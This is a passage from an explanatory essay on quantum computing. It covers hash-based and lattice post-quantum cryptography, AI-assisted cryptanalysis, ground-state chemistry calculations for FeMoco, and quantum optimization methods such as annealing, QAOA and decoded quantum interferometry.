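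AI systems also find mistakes in cryptographic constructions built on lattice problems. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, report that AI agents broke eight published constructions, most of them based on lattices. One was a commitment scheme, which should prevent users from changing a message after committing to it, but this one let them reveal any message they chose. None of the attacks solved the underlying hard problem. The results are a good reason to check designs with AI, but only weak evidence that lattice problems themselves are easy.

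### Signatures from hash functions

Hash-based signatures need much less structure. In a scheme Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, the signer picks two random strings and publishes the hash of each. The signer then reveals the first string to sign "no" or the second to sign "yes". Anyone can check the revealed string by hashing it. A forger would have to find a preimage of the other published hash, meaning an input that produces it. Longer messages need a pair of strings for each bit. SLH-DSA refines this idea and uses trees of hashes so that one short public key covers a huge number of signatures.

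Finding a preimage is a blind search unless the hash function has a weakness, so Grover's algorithm gives its usual quadratic speedup. The smallest version of SLH-DSA uses 128-bit hash values, and others use 192-bit and 256-bit values. Finding a preimage of a 128-bit value would take about as many rounds as searching for a 128-bit encryption key, which is far too many to be feasible. The disadvantage of SLH-DSA is that its signatures are large, at about 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes for ML-DSA.

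Many signature systems sign a hash of the message instead of the message itself, so if a forger finds two messages with the same hash, called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Finding a collision is easier than finding a preimage, because any matching pair will do. For a hash function with N possible outputs, a classical computer needs about √N hashes, or 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit hash function.

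Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp found a quantum method for finding two inputs with the same hash in about N^(1/3) steps, where N is the number of possible hashes. It stores the hashes of N^(1/3) inputs in a table, then uses Grover's algorithm to look for another input whose hash is in the table. About one input in N^(2/3) qualifies, so the search takes about N^(1/3) rounds, the square root of N^(2/3). Aaronson and Yaoyun Shi proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better for a black-box function with many colliding pairs, and Zhandry later proved the same limit for random functions.

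For a 256-bit hash function, N^(1/3) is about 2⁸⁵. The table would also have about 2⁸⁵ entries, filling more than 10²⁷ bytes, and the quantum computer would have to look up entries in superposition in every round. Daniel J. Bernstein pointed out in 2009 that an attacker with that much hardware could find a collision faster by building 2⁸⁵ classical processors and running them together, since each would need only about 2⁴³ steps. A later quantum method by André Chailloux, María Naya-Plasencia and André Schrottenloher needs only about 2⁵¹ table entries, in ordinary memory, but takes about 2¹⁰² steps. SLH-DSA also mixes a fresh value into each message before hashing it, so collisions prepared in advance are of little use.

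These limits apply to black boxes, while a real hash function is a public program that an attacker can study. But it probably contains less useful structure than a lattice system, because public-key encryption needs a mathematical relation that lets the key's owner reverse an operation anyone can perform. Nobody needs to reverse a hash function, so its designers can scramble the input until no simple relation is left, and add more rounds for extra safety. Shor's algorithm needs a period, and nobody has found anything similar in the standard hash functions.

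Researchers have found weaknesses in some older hash functions. In 2017, they used a classical attack to produce a collision in SHA-1 with about 2⁶³ computations instead of the expected 2⁸⁰. Anthropic reports that Claude later improved attacks on SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten, and on the lattice-based scheme HAWK-256 by a factor of about 67 million. Two examples are weak evidence, but the difference is what one would expect if hash functions have less structure to find than lattice schemes.

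A safe hash function doesn't guarantee that everything built from it is safe. Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem combines a random function with an error-correcting code, and the code's structure lets a quantum computer solve the problem exponentially faster than a classical computer. Hash functions also can't replace ML-KEM for key exchange. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that a random function used only as a black box isn't enough for strangers to agree on a key that is hard for an eavesdropper to find. Key exchange therefore seems to need structure that attackers might exploit.

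### Would a superintelligence find more structure?

Past attacks suggest that a superintelligence would find weaknesses in at least some post-quantum systems. *Beyond LWE* describes how classical attacks in 2022 broke SIKE and Rainbow, two candidates outside the lattice and hash-based families. Breaking Rainbow's smallest version took about 53 hours on a laptop. Since 2024, researchers have also found structural weaknesses in the codes behind Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme studied for more than 40 years. The German government's information security agency now advises against new uses of the scheme.

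But finding more structure might not be enough to break a system. HAWK lost half its effective key length but remained exponentially hard to attack. Anthropic's algorithm changed the theory of module lattices without making the smallest standard keys easier to break. A superintelligence would need a method fast enough to work at the key sizes people use. For unstructured lattices, it would also have to find a regularity that the designers didn't put there.

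A full proof of security is unlikely to come soon. If P equalled NP, a classical computer could solve LWE efficiently, so proving LWE hard would also prove that P and NP differ. Researchers might instead hope to prove that breaking structured lattices is as hard as breaking unstructured ones. Anthropic's algorithm makes such a proof much less plausible for low ranks and large rings, because the proof could turn the algorithm into a fast attack on unstructured lattices as well.

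The clearest warning would be a fall in the estimated resources needed for an attack at n = 256 and ranks 2 to 4, the sizes in ML-KEM. An attack that scales better with rank would be more worrying than one with a smaller constant, because users could no longer restore security with little overhead by adding blocks. For unstructured LWE, the warning would be a dihedral algorithm that needs only polynomially many states and works even if a few are bad. Chen's and Simon's claims show why such a result should come with a complete proof, preferably a computer-checked one.

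## Simulating molecules and materials

Feynman originally wanted a quantum computer to simulate other quantum systems. Scientists may want to know how such a system changes over time, or to find its ground state, the state in which its electrons have the lowest possible energy. The case for a large quantum advantage is much stronger for simulating change over time, but most estimates of what quantum computers could do for chemistry concern ground states.

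### Why exact calculations grow so fast

Electrons in a molecule occupy orbitals, each of which can hold one electron with spin up and one with spin down. A configuration specifies which orbitals the electrons of each spin occupy, and the molecule's quantum state has an amplitude for every configuration. The simplest model of a hydrogen molecule has two orbitals and one electron of each spin, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 configurations.

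Fe₂S₂, a small cluster of two iron and two sulfur atoms, already has far more configurations. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, use a model of it with 30 electrons in 20 orbitals. There are 15,504 ways to place the 15 spin-up electrons and just as many for the 15 spin-down electrons, so there are about 240 million configurations. An ordinary computer can still solve this model exactly. Fe₄S₄, with 54 electrons in 36 orbitals, has about 9 × 10¹⁵ configurations. FeMoco, the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulfur that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, has about 4 × 10³⁵ in a model with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. No classical computer could store an amplitude for each of them. A quantum computer needs two qubits per orbital, one for each spin, which comes to 152 for FeMoco, plus more for working space.

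A long list of numbers doesn't prove that a problem is hard, just as it doesn't for coins whose tosses depend on one another. Nearly all classical methods in chemistry rely on finding a compact description of the amplitudes that matter.

### Simulating change over time

Under the Schrödinger equation, a system's state after a time t is its initial state multiplied by e^(−iHt), where the Hamiltonian H describes the system's energy. Hamiltonian simulation means finding gates that apply the same operation to a set of qubits. The simplest method is Trotterization.

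1. Let each qubit record whether an electron fills a particular place.
2. Write H as a sum of terms that are each simple enough for a short sequence of gates. A term for the repulsion between two electrons involves at most four orbitals, so 76 orbitals give at most 76⁴, or about 33 million, such terms.
3. Divide t into r short slices. In each slice, apply the gates for every term, one term after another.

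The slices are necessary because the order of the terms matters. For two terms A and B, the error with r slices is at most t²/(2r) times the size of AB − BA. For example, if A flips a qubit's bit, B flips its sign, and t is 1, then 100 slices keep the error below 0.01. Newer methods replace the slices with a circuit that contains H, scaled down by a factor λ, and repeat it a number of times proportional to λ. With either method, the number of gates grows only as a fixed power of the number of orbitals.

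Classical computers probably can't simulate every quantum system quickly. Some physical systems can imitate the gates of any quantum program as they evolve, so a fast classical method for simulating all quantum systems could also run Shor's algorithm. Classical computers could then factor large numbers quickly, which no known classical algorithm can do.

Some systems can still be easy to simulate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* that heavy atoms often move almost as classical physics predicts, and that some systems lose energy to their surroundings so quickly that a simpler description may be enough.

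### Measuring an energy by phase estimation

If a molecule is in a state with a definite energy E, evolving it for a time t only multiplies the state by e^(−iEt), which turns every amplitude through the same angle. Phase estimation measures that angle to find the energy. Suppose the amplitudes turn through 5/8 of a circle in one unit of time. In binary, 5/8 is 0.101, and a quantum computer can find these digits from last to first.

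1. Put an extra qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and let the molecule evolve for four units of time only in the part where the qubit is 1. The amplitudes there turn through 2½ circles, which has the same effect as half a circle and flips their sign. A Hadamard gate on the extra qubit then gives 1, the last digit.
2. Reset the extra qubit and repeat with two units of time. The amplitudes turn through 1¼ circles. The known last digit accounts for the quarter, so the computer undoes it. No turn is left and the result is 0.
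3. Repeat with one unit of time. After undoing the 1/8 that the last digit contributes, half a circle is left and the result is 1.

Each additional binary digit doubles the longest evolution, so halving the error doubles the running time. Chemists usually aim for an error of about one kilocalorie per mole, known as chemical accuracy, because an error of that size changes a predicted reaction rate at room temperature about fivefold. The total energy of the FeMoco model is about −22,140 hartrees (the usual unit in these calculations), so chemical accuracy requires knowing it to within one part in 14 million.

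Phase estimation doesn't find the ground state by itself. If the starting state is a superposition of states with different energies, the measurement returns one of those energies at random. The amplitude of the true ground state in the starting state is the overlap, S, and its square is the chance of getting the right energy. The total cost is therefore about

(1/S²) × (cost of preparing the starting state + cost of one phase estimation)

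An overlap of 0.5 requires about four attempts, and one of 0.001 about a million.

Quantum computers can't efficiently find a good starting state for every system unless they can efficiently solve NP-complete problems. For example, a 3-SAT formula can be encoded as a system whose energy is the number of clauses an assignment leaves unsatisfied, so its lowest energy is zero exactly when the formula has a solution. The general ground-state problem is QMA-hard, so it is probably even harder than NP-complete problems. A quantum computer can efficiently simulate how any reasonable system changes over time, but it can efficiently find a ground state only if it is given a good guess or the system has some helpful feature.

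### The dispute over exponential advantage

Real molecules may be much easier than these worst cases, but quantum computers have an exponential advantage only if the molecules are easy for them and still exponentially hard for classical computers. Lee and colleagues looked for evidence that this is typical and found none. The group wasn't made up only of sceptics, since it included Google's Ryan Babbush and John Preskill, the physicist who coined the term "quantum supremacy".

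The usual starting state for simulating an iron–sulfur cluster is a single electron configuration. As the number of metal atoms grew from two to eight, the best configuration's chance of success fell roughly exponentially, to about one in ten million for FeMoco. More elaborate starting states did better but showed the same decline.

Another way to prepare a ground state is to start with a simpler system and slowly change it into the real one. When the team tested this on a 24-qubit model of the smallest cluster, the time needed varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting system. It was long when the initial state had little overlap with the final one, much as in blind search. Preparation took less time than phase estimation only when the starting system already included the interactions among 20 of the 24 qubits, which would mean solving most of the problem before using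 the quantum computer.

Lee and colleagues also examined how classical methods scale. For hydrocarbon chains with 20 to 120 carbon atoms, the running time grew almost in proportion to length. When they compared chains of 2 to 20 carbon atoms with experimental measurements, the error per carbon atom stayed about the same. A different method had similar success with a simplified magnet of up to 1,000 sites. These examples are easier than many real materials, and Lee and colleagues say that their results prove nothing about exponential growth in general.

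The main argument against an exponential quantum advantage is more persuasive than any one of the tests. If a classical method can find a good starting state, it may also be able to improve that state until the energy is accurate enough. A quantum computer has an exponential advantage only if finding a good starting state is easy and improving it is exponentially hard for classical methods. Nobody has found a family of realistic molecules for which both are true.

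Supporters of quantum chemistry answer that an exponential advantage isn't necessary, and Lee and colleagues agree that a polynomial or even a constant-factor speedup could be very useful. Whether such a speedup would be useful depends on the computing resources the calculations actually require, which researchers have worked out most carefully for the molecule FeMoco.

### The falling quantum cost of FeMoco

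Markus Reiher and colleagues published the first detailed estimate in 2017, for a model with 54 orbitals. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) gives that estimate as about 10¹⁵ T gates on 111 logical qubits. T gates, like Toffoli gates, are resource-intensive under error correction. By 2025, better algorithms had cut the number of gates about three-million-fold, to 3.4 × 10⁸, though they used 1,137 logical qubits. Much of the reduction came from rewriting the Hamiltonian so that λ is smaller and each repetition takes fewer gates.

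Google's 2025 estimate used one of these methods, and *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) closely reproduced its qubit counts and running times. Since then, Low, Huggins and colleagues have packed logical qubits more tightly on ordinary superconducting hardware (*A Denser Planar Surface Code*, 2026). Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues designed a machine that uses cat qubits (*Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, 2026), and Koh and colleagues considered trapped ions.

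| Estimate | Orbitals | Physical qubits | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (2025) | 54 | 3.2 million | 2.7 hours |
| Google (2025) | 76 | 4.5 million | 8.6 hours |
| Low and colleagues | 54 | 89,000 | Under a month |
| Low and colleagues | 54 | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days |
| Koh and colleagues | 76 | 6.1 to 15.7 million | 1.4 days |

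The cat-qubit figures depend on bit flips, the errors that these qubits suppress, occurring only roughly once per 10¹⁶ operations. If the rate were one per 10¹¹, the smaller model would need about 12,000 qubits. AI-designed circuits may reduce all these requirements further.

### How classical computers caught up

The 2017 model turned out to be a poor test. In Quantum Frontiers' *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing*, Garnet Chan explains that standard methods could solve it in a few hours on a laptop. The real cluster has many unpaired electrons, whose spins and positions are hard to work out, but the model's ground state had none. Chan's group therefore introduced the 76-orbital model in 2019, which most later estimates have used as the benchmark.

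In January 2026 the group estimated that model's ground-state energy on classical computers (Zhai, Li and colleagues, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*). They treated the problem as ranking many fairly simple candidates. Combining 35 arrangements of the metal atoms' spins, 18 ways to assign extra electrons to the iron atoms, and 125 choices of orbital for those electrons gives 78,750 candidates. The group ranked them with a method that needed little computation, passed the best 840 to a more accurate one, and continued until three remained.

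They then used two very different methods on the leading candidates. Coupled cluster theory starts from one configuration and adds corrections for electrons that move singly, in pairs, in threes and in fours. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) arranges the orbitals in a chain and limits how much entanglement it keeps between parts of the chain. The two methods gave energies of −22,140.4111 and −22,140.4101 hartrees, which differ by less than chemical accuracy. The group's cautious estimate of the error is ±1.25 kilocalories per mole.

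The calculation relies on extrapolation. The lowest energy that DMRG reached directly, which is a strict upper limit on the true value, was almost nine kilocalories per mole above the final estimate. The DMRG work took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. At perfect efficiency, the supercomputer Frontier could do it in 46 seconds, but would need about 23 hours to reach chemical accuracy without extrapolation. Google's estimate for a quantum computer is 8.6 hours. The classical approach is therefore much faster if one trusts the extrapolation, but without it the two times are close.

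The group also used its understanding of the molecule to improve the quantum starting state. By using separate orbitals for spin-up and spin-down electrons, it found a single configuration with an overlap of about 0.45 with the low-energy states, so a few runs of phase estimation would probably be enough. This fits the argument of Lee and colleagues, since the same idea made the quantum calculation practical and the classical one possible. A superintelligence would probably be much better than people at finding such ideas, and each improvement in its guesses would leave less work for the quantum computer.

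Chan's critics doubt that the success will carry over to other molecules. James Whitfield, a quantum computing theorist at Dartmouth College, said in Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026) that twenty years of work might solve almost any single problem. He expects quantum computers to be more useful for simulating how a system changes over time. Chan replies that similar methods have worked on clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms. He would also welcome a quantum computer, partly because phase estimation has a known error if the starting state is good.

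Koh and colleagues compared the costs of quantum and classical calculations for FeMoco and six other molecular models. They assumed that an hour on the quantum computer would cost $7,000, roughly the price of reserving a 36-qubit machine today, although the calculations would need millions of physical qubits. At that price, classical computers were cheaper for six of the seven models. For FeMoco, the two would cost the same if the quantum computer's price were between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how the team extrapolated the classical cost. Size was a poor guide to difficulty, as the break-even price was about $170 an hour for Fe₄S₄, which has 36 orbitals, but only 11 cents for a ruthenium catalyst with 100.

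They also found mistakes in published classical results for an enzyme that breaks down drugs. One DMRG energy was about 20 kilocalories per mole too high because the calculation had settled in the wrong state while appearing to have converged. This supports the complaint that classical error estimates are unreliable. But phase estimation starting from that state would almost certainly have failed too, with less than a one in ten billion chance of giving the right energy.

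### What classical AI can do

Neural networks are a newer classical approach, and their use here is relevant to Hassabis's view that classical AI can do much of what people want quantum computers for. A neural wave function is a network that takes the positions of a molecule's electrons and returns an amplitude. Training adjusts the network to lower the average energy at randomly sampled positions. No state has an energy below the true minimum, so a lower average is a better estimate of that minimum, apart from sampling error. Unlike AlphaFold, such a network can learn from the equations alone, without laboratory data.

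Jiang, Wen and colleagues found in *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (2025) that the error falls steadily as the neural network and its computing budget grow. For molecules as large as benzene, the error fell below a quarter of the threshold for chemical accuracy. Training a new network for every molecule takes a lot of computing, so other researchers train one network on many molecules. One such network, Orbformer, described in *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions* (2025), can model the breaking of chemical bonds, where many standard methods fail. *Position* (2026) reports that Orbformer was trained on 22,000 molecular structures.

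Metals are harder for neural networks. In *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025), a network came within about 0.3 kilocalories per mole of the DMRG energy for Fe₂S₂, but that cluster is small enough to solve exactly. *Toward Predictive Hydride Bond Energetics with Neural-Network Wavefunctions* (2026) reports good results for compounds of hydrogen with titanium and similar metals, but says that compounds with metals further along the same rows of the periodic table remain an unsolved challenge. Networks have started to be applied to larger clusters, and Koh and colleagues cite a calculation on FeMoco, presented at a 2026 supercomputing conference, that combined a neural wave function with a random-sampling method and ran for under two hours on 1,280 computing nodes.

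Density functional theory is the most widely used method in chemistry. It replaces the amplitudes with the density of electrons at each point in space. An exact rule for getting the energy from the density exists, but nobody knows a usable form of it, so chemists use approximations called functionals. DeepMind and Microsoft have trained networks to produce better functionals, mostly using data on small molecules of light elements. Functionals in general have trouble with metals, such as those in FeMoco. Zhai and colleagues note that the predicted energy order of FeMoco's spin arrangements depends heavily on the choice of functional. Most earlier studies missed one family of arrangements that the group's more accurate calculations place among the lowest in energy.

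Learned force fields leave out the electrons and predict the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours, so they can follow huge numbers of atoms for a long time. But they usually learn from density functional calculations and inherit their errors, and they can't show what electrons do, such as how they behave after a molecule absorbs light. For difficult metals, a quantum computer could supply more accurate training examples for both learned functionals and force fields.

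### Quantum experiments so far

Existing quantum computers are far too small and noisy for phase estimation on FeMoco, so most experiments simulate how simpler systems change over time. In October 2025, Google reported using 65 qubits to measure how a disturbance spreads and returns, about 13,000 times faster than its estimate for the Frontier supercomputer. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes three results from July 2026. In one, IBM and the software company Qedma simulated the behaviour of a model material on up to 74 qubits, and several leading classical methods failed to give consistent answers (IBM, 2026).

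Disagreement among classical methods shows that those methods are struggling, but a better one may still succeed. In 2023, IBM ran a simulation on 127 qubits, and researchers reproduced it on ordinary computers within weeks. Researchers also dispute whether classical methods can match quantum annealers' simulations of disordered magnets. Greene (2026) reports in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* that IBM has challenged others to prove its new claims wrong. The company also maintains a public tracker that compares such claims with classical results.

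Experiments on real chemistry are less advanced. In *Accelerating Quantum-Classical Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo with Shadow-Trained Neural Quantum States* (2026), Provazza, Knitter and colleagues used data from an IonQ quantum computer to study a reaction at a nickel atom. Hardware noise made the standard calculation qualitatively wrong, and they recovered the expected energies only after training a neural network to allow for the noise. A simulation of more than a million atoms used a quantum computer for part of the work, but it was "not quite a quantum triumph yet" (Highfield, *How Science Works*, 2026).

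### What would decide the dispute

Quantum computers seem likely to help most with questions about how electrons move, such as how molecules react to light or how a material behaves just after a strong pulse of energy. Accurate ground states would be most useful for catalysts and magnetic materials, where classical methods often disagree. The benefits may be smaller than enthusiasts suggest. Chan rejects as false the claim that nitrogenase, the enzyme that contains FeMoco, uses much less energy than the industrial process for making fertilizer, and argues that bacteria may use more energy than a modern factory. This weakens the common argument that understanding the enzyme would save much of the energy that factories use to make fertilizer.

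The strongest evidence of an exponential quantum advantage for ground-state problems would be a series of ever larger real systems in which good starting states remain easy to find while the computation required by every known classical method grows exponentially. These systems would probably have to be materials, since no enzyme cofactor contains more transition-metal atoms than FeMoco.

FeMoco could provide a practical test sooner. Its resting state is only the start of a reaction that probably has about eight steps, and chemists still don't know what happens in most of them. If classical methods predict those steps and experiments confirm the predictions, there will be little reason to use a quantum computer for this enzyme. If classical methods keep giving conflicting results, a quantum calculation with a known error could show which one to trust.

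## Combinatorial optimization by annealing, variational circuits and decoding

Combinatorial optimization means choosing the best of a huge but finite number of arrangements, such as delivery routes, factory schedules or chip layouts. Many of these problems are NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete ones), so an efficient quantum method that always finds the best arrangement is unlikely to exist. But planners seldom need a perfect answer. A quantum computer could still be useful if it found better approximate answers, or found exact ones faster, even if the time required still grew exponentially.

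The usual test problem is Max-Cut, which involves dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. For example, four nodes, A, B, C and D, can be joined in a square by the links AB, BC, CD and DA, with a 0 or 1 marking each node's group. Of the sixteen possible strings, 0101 and 1010 cut all four links, 0000 and 1111 cut none, and the other twelve cut two, so a random guess is perfect one time in eight. This example is easy to solve by grouping opposite corners, but Max-Cut is NP-hard in general.

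### Quantum annealing and the energy gap

A quantum annealer represents the problem as a system of qubits whose lowest-energy state is the best answer. For the square, every cut link lowers the energy by 1 and every uncut link raises it by 1, so the two perfect cuts have energy −4. The machine begins with a different energy function, whose ground state is an equal superposition of all sixteen strings, and gradually replaces it with the one for the problem:

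H(s) = −(1 − s)(X_A + X_B + X_C + X_D) + s(Z_A Z_B + Z_B Z_C + Z_C Z_D + Z_D Z_A)

Here s rises from 0 to 1, X flips a qubit, and the product of two Zs is −1 if the two qubits differ and +1 if they match.

According to the adiabatic theorem, a system that starts in its ground state stays close to it if the energy function changes slowly enough. The speed limit depends on the gap, the energy difference between the ground state and the next state the system could jump to. In the theorem's usual approximate form, the time required is proportional to 1/gap², using the smallest gap along the way. In the square, the gap is 4 at the start, about 1.53 halfway through, and 4 again at the end. For a ring with an even number n of nodes, the smallest gap is 4 sin(π/2n), or about 2π/n, so the time grows only as n².

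On harder problems the gap can shrink exponentially as the number of variables grows. This tends to happen when two very different arrangements have almost the same energy late in the process. The ground state switches from one to the other, and the system can follow only by changing many qubits at once. If each extra variable halves the gap, the annealing time quadruples with each one. Boris Altshuler, Hari Krovi and Jérémie Roland argued in 2010 that gaps close exponentially on random instances of an NP-complete problem. Blind search also has an exponentially small gap, about 1/√N at its smallest for N items. Annealing at a constant speed then takes about N steps, but Roland and Nicolas Cerf showed that slowing down only near the smallest gap reduces this to about √N, as in Grover's algorithm.

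Quantum annealing has an advantage over simulated annealing when a tall, thin barrier surrounds the best answer. Simulated annealing has to climb the barrier, which can take exponential time, while a quantum system can tunnel through it. But Elizabeth Crosson and Aram Harrow proved that on the standard example, a classical algorithm that imitates the quantum process also gets through in polynomial time.

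Short-path algorithms take another approach and stop before the gap becomes too small. They jump to the ground state of an energy function that includes only a small contribution from the problem, then use amplitude amplification to find the best answer. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* reports a numerical estimate of about 2^(0.43n) steps for one family of problems, compared with 2^(0.5n) for Grover's algorithm. François Le Gall and Suguru Tamaki have since found classical algorithms with better proven running times on the problems in the original analysis. For some other problems, such as finding the largest set of unlinked nodes in certain dense, regular networks, short-path algorithms still offer a greater than quadratic speedup over all known classical algorithms.

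### What D-Wave's magnet simulation showed

D-Wave sells annealers with thousands of noisy qubits and no full error correction. In March 2025 its researchers reported in *Science* that one of these machines had simulated disordered magnets that classical computers could not practically simulate. They gave the qubits random couplings, changed the energy function within nanoseconds, and measured how the qubits' final values were related. They estimated that, in the hardest cases, the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years to match what the annealer did in minutes.

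Two groups challenged the claim almost immediately. Joseph Tindall and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute used tensor networks, which store the amplitudes in compressed form, to reproduce results for two- and three-dimensional magnets. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo, at EPFL in Switzerland, simulated magnets of up to 128 qubits using a compact formula for the amplitudes. D-Wave replied that neither group had matched its full set of sizes, connection patterns and measurements. The classical results still weaken the million-year estimate, which assumed a less suitable classical method.

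If D-Wave is right, the experiment adds to the evidence that quantum machines are good at simulating change over time, but it was not a success in optimization. The researchers wanted to see what a quantum magnet does after a sudden change, so they changed the energy function too quickly for the qubits to stay in the ground state. They judged the output by how well it agreed with quantum mechanics, not by how low its energy was.

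A separate 2025 paper did claim an advantage in optimization, reporting that a D-Wave annealer's running time grew more slowly with problem size than that of the best classical heuristic at finding good approximate solutions to a class of problems that includes Max-Cut. *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization* (2025) then tested a different classical method, which imitates chaotic motion, and found that it scaled at least as well as the annealer. The paper concludes that current annealers are unlikely to show a clear advantage on these problems, though future ones might on some sparse networks.

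### QAOA and its alternating steps

The quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA), which Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann proposed in 2014, replaces the gradual change of annealing with a sequence of gates. It starts from an equal superposition and applies layers, each with two steps.

1. The phase step turns each string's amplitude through an angle proportional to the string's score, which in Max-Cut is the number of cut links.
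2. The mixing step changes each |0⟩ into cos β |0⟩ − i sin β |1⟩, and each |1⟩ into cos β |1⟩ − i sin β |0⟩. This moves amplitude between strings, which produces interference.

For the square, a good choice is 45 degrees per cut link in the phase step and β = 22.5 degrees in the mixing step. After one layer, a measurement cuts all four links 53 percent of the time, two links 44 percent of the time and none 3 percent of the time, for an average of three. A second layer with suitable angles makes the cut perfect every time.

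Larger networks need more layers because information spreads by only one link per layer. In a long ring, the best cut alternates between 0 and 1, so nodes on opposite sides have to agree on which positions get a 0. With p layers, QAOA cuts on average at most (2p + 1)/(2p + 2) of the links in an even ring until p reaches half the number of nodes. A ring of 1,000 nodes therefore needs 500 layers for a perfect cut, while an ordinary program can go round the ring alternating 0 and 1. Sergey Bravyi and colleagues proved a more general limit. On some well-connected networks whose best cut includes every link, QAOA cuts only slightly more than five-sixths of the links if the number of layers grows more slowly than the logarithm of the network's size. A classical computer can easily find the best cut of these networks too.

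Adding layers also means choosing more angles, which an ordinary computer adjusts by trial and error to improve the measured score. Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that if a variational circuit is deep and fairly random, adjusting the angles hardly changes the score, and the effect shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. With 50 qubits, the typical slope could be around 2⁻²⁵, and distinguishing it from the randomness of measurement would take about 10¹⁵ runs. A superintelligence could not overcome this by analysing the measurements more cleverly, because they contain so little information. It would have to work out good angles from theory or from smaller versions of the problem.

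### The evidence from low-autocorrelation sequences

Researchers tried the second approach on low-autocorrelation binary sequences (LABS), a problem from radar design. The aim is to find a string of N plus and minus ones that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible. For each shift, researchers multiply every entry by the entry that many places later, add the products and square the sum. A string's score is the total of these squares. For + + + −, the sums for shifts of one, two and three are 1, 0 and −1, so the score is 2, the lowest possible for four entries.

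In *Evidence of Scaling Advantage for the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2023), Shaydulin, Li and colleagues chose QAOA's angles on small cases and reused them on larger ones. They simulated the algorithm on sequences of up to 40 entries, using as many as 1,024 graphics processors per run. The table shows how the time to find a best sequence grows. For branch and bound, that time also includes proving that no better sequence exists.

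| Method | Machine | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | Classical | 1.73ᴺ |
| QAOA with 12 layers | Quantum | 1.46ᴺ |
| Memetic tabu search | Classical | 1.34ᴺ |
| QAOA with quantum minimum-finding | Quantum | 1.21ᴺ |

Memetic tabu search improves a population of candidates by combining them and making local changes. Quantum minimum-finding is a form of amplitude amplification that looks for the lowest score.

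QAOA alone scales worse than the best classical heuristic, but QAOA with minimum-finding scales better. Shaydulin and colleagues acknowledge that a quantum computer might also speed up memetic tabu search quadratically. Its scaling would then be about 1.16ᴺ, which is better than the 1.21ᴺ of QAOA with minimum-finding. The results are therefore good evidence that some quantum method can improve on classical LABS solvers in theory, but weaker evidence for QAOA in particular. Using more than 12 QAOA layers also did not improve the scaling.

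A rough calculation shows that little of this advantage might remain in practice. If each quantum step is one Toffoli gate and each classical step is one processor step, at the speeds in Google's 2020 estimate, QAOA with minimum-finding would overtake one processor core at about N = 130, after a run of almost four months. It would overtake a million cores only at about N = 264, after tens of billions of years. These assumptions favour the quantum computer because real quantum steps contain many gates, but quantum gates may also become much faster.

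Results for satisfiability problems are similar. For random 8-SAT formulas close to the point where solutions disappear, the time grows as about 1.23ⁿ for QAOA and 1.25ⁿ for a leading classical heuristic. Amplitude amplification reduces QAOA's scaling to 1.11ⁿ, but it would also reduce the classical heuristic's to about 1.12ⁿ if it could be applied to it. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* cites an estimate that amplified QAOA would break even at 179 variables after about 15 hours, on a machine with roughly 74 million physical qubits.

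Growth rates from small cases can also mislead. *Evidence of scaling advantage on an NP-Complete problem with enhanced quantum solvers* (2025) reports growth of 1.006ⁿ for a QAOA-based solver and 1.013ⁿ for classical solvers, on problems with up to 65 variables. At 65 variables, the two differ by a factor of only about 1.6, so a small change in the fit could reverse the conclusion.

### The error-corrected runs of November 2026

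On 19 November 2026 the hardware company Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase published runs of QAOA on error-corrected qubits. Perlin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, encoded each logical qubit in seven trapped ions. On LABS problems with five and six entries, using more gates to set the angles precisely improved performance, even though each extra gate could introduce an error. The encoded circuits did about as well as the same circuits on bare physical qubits for problems with up to eight entries, but worse at nine.

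The largest run used 97 physical qubits and 2,132 two-qubit gates to choose among 12 financial assets. It did better than random guessing, but a version with one layer instead of two did better still because it had fewer gates and so fewer errors. The team had also picked an example that needed few of the most error-prone gates. Twelve assets allow only 4,096 possible portfolios, which a laptop can check almost instantly.

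The experiment advanced the hardware. Every component was designed so that a single error inside it could still be corrected, but Perlin and colleagues note that this did not make the whole computation fault-tolerant. Error correction also had not yet made the algorithm more accurate than it was without encoding.

### Turning optimization into error correction

Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI) has produced the best evidence for a superpolynomial speedup in optimization. DQI uses a Fourier transform to make good answers interfere constructively (Jordan, Shutty and colleagues, 2024, *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry*).

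1. Prepare four qubits, one for each link, in a superposition of "no link" with amplitude 1/√2 and each single link with amplitude −1/√8.
2. In a second set of qubits, one for each node, record which nodes the link joins. The link AB gives 1100, for example.
3. Erase the first set, since leftover information would prevent interference. To do this, the computer has to work out the link from the nodes, so 1100 has to lead back to AB.
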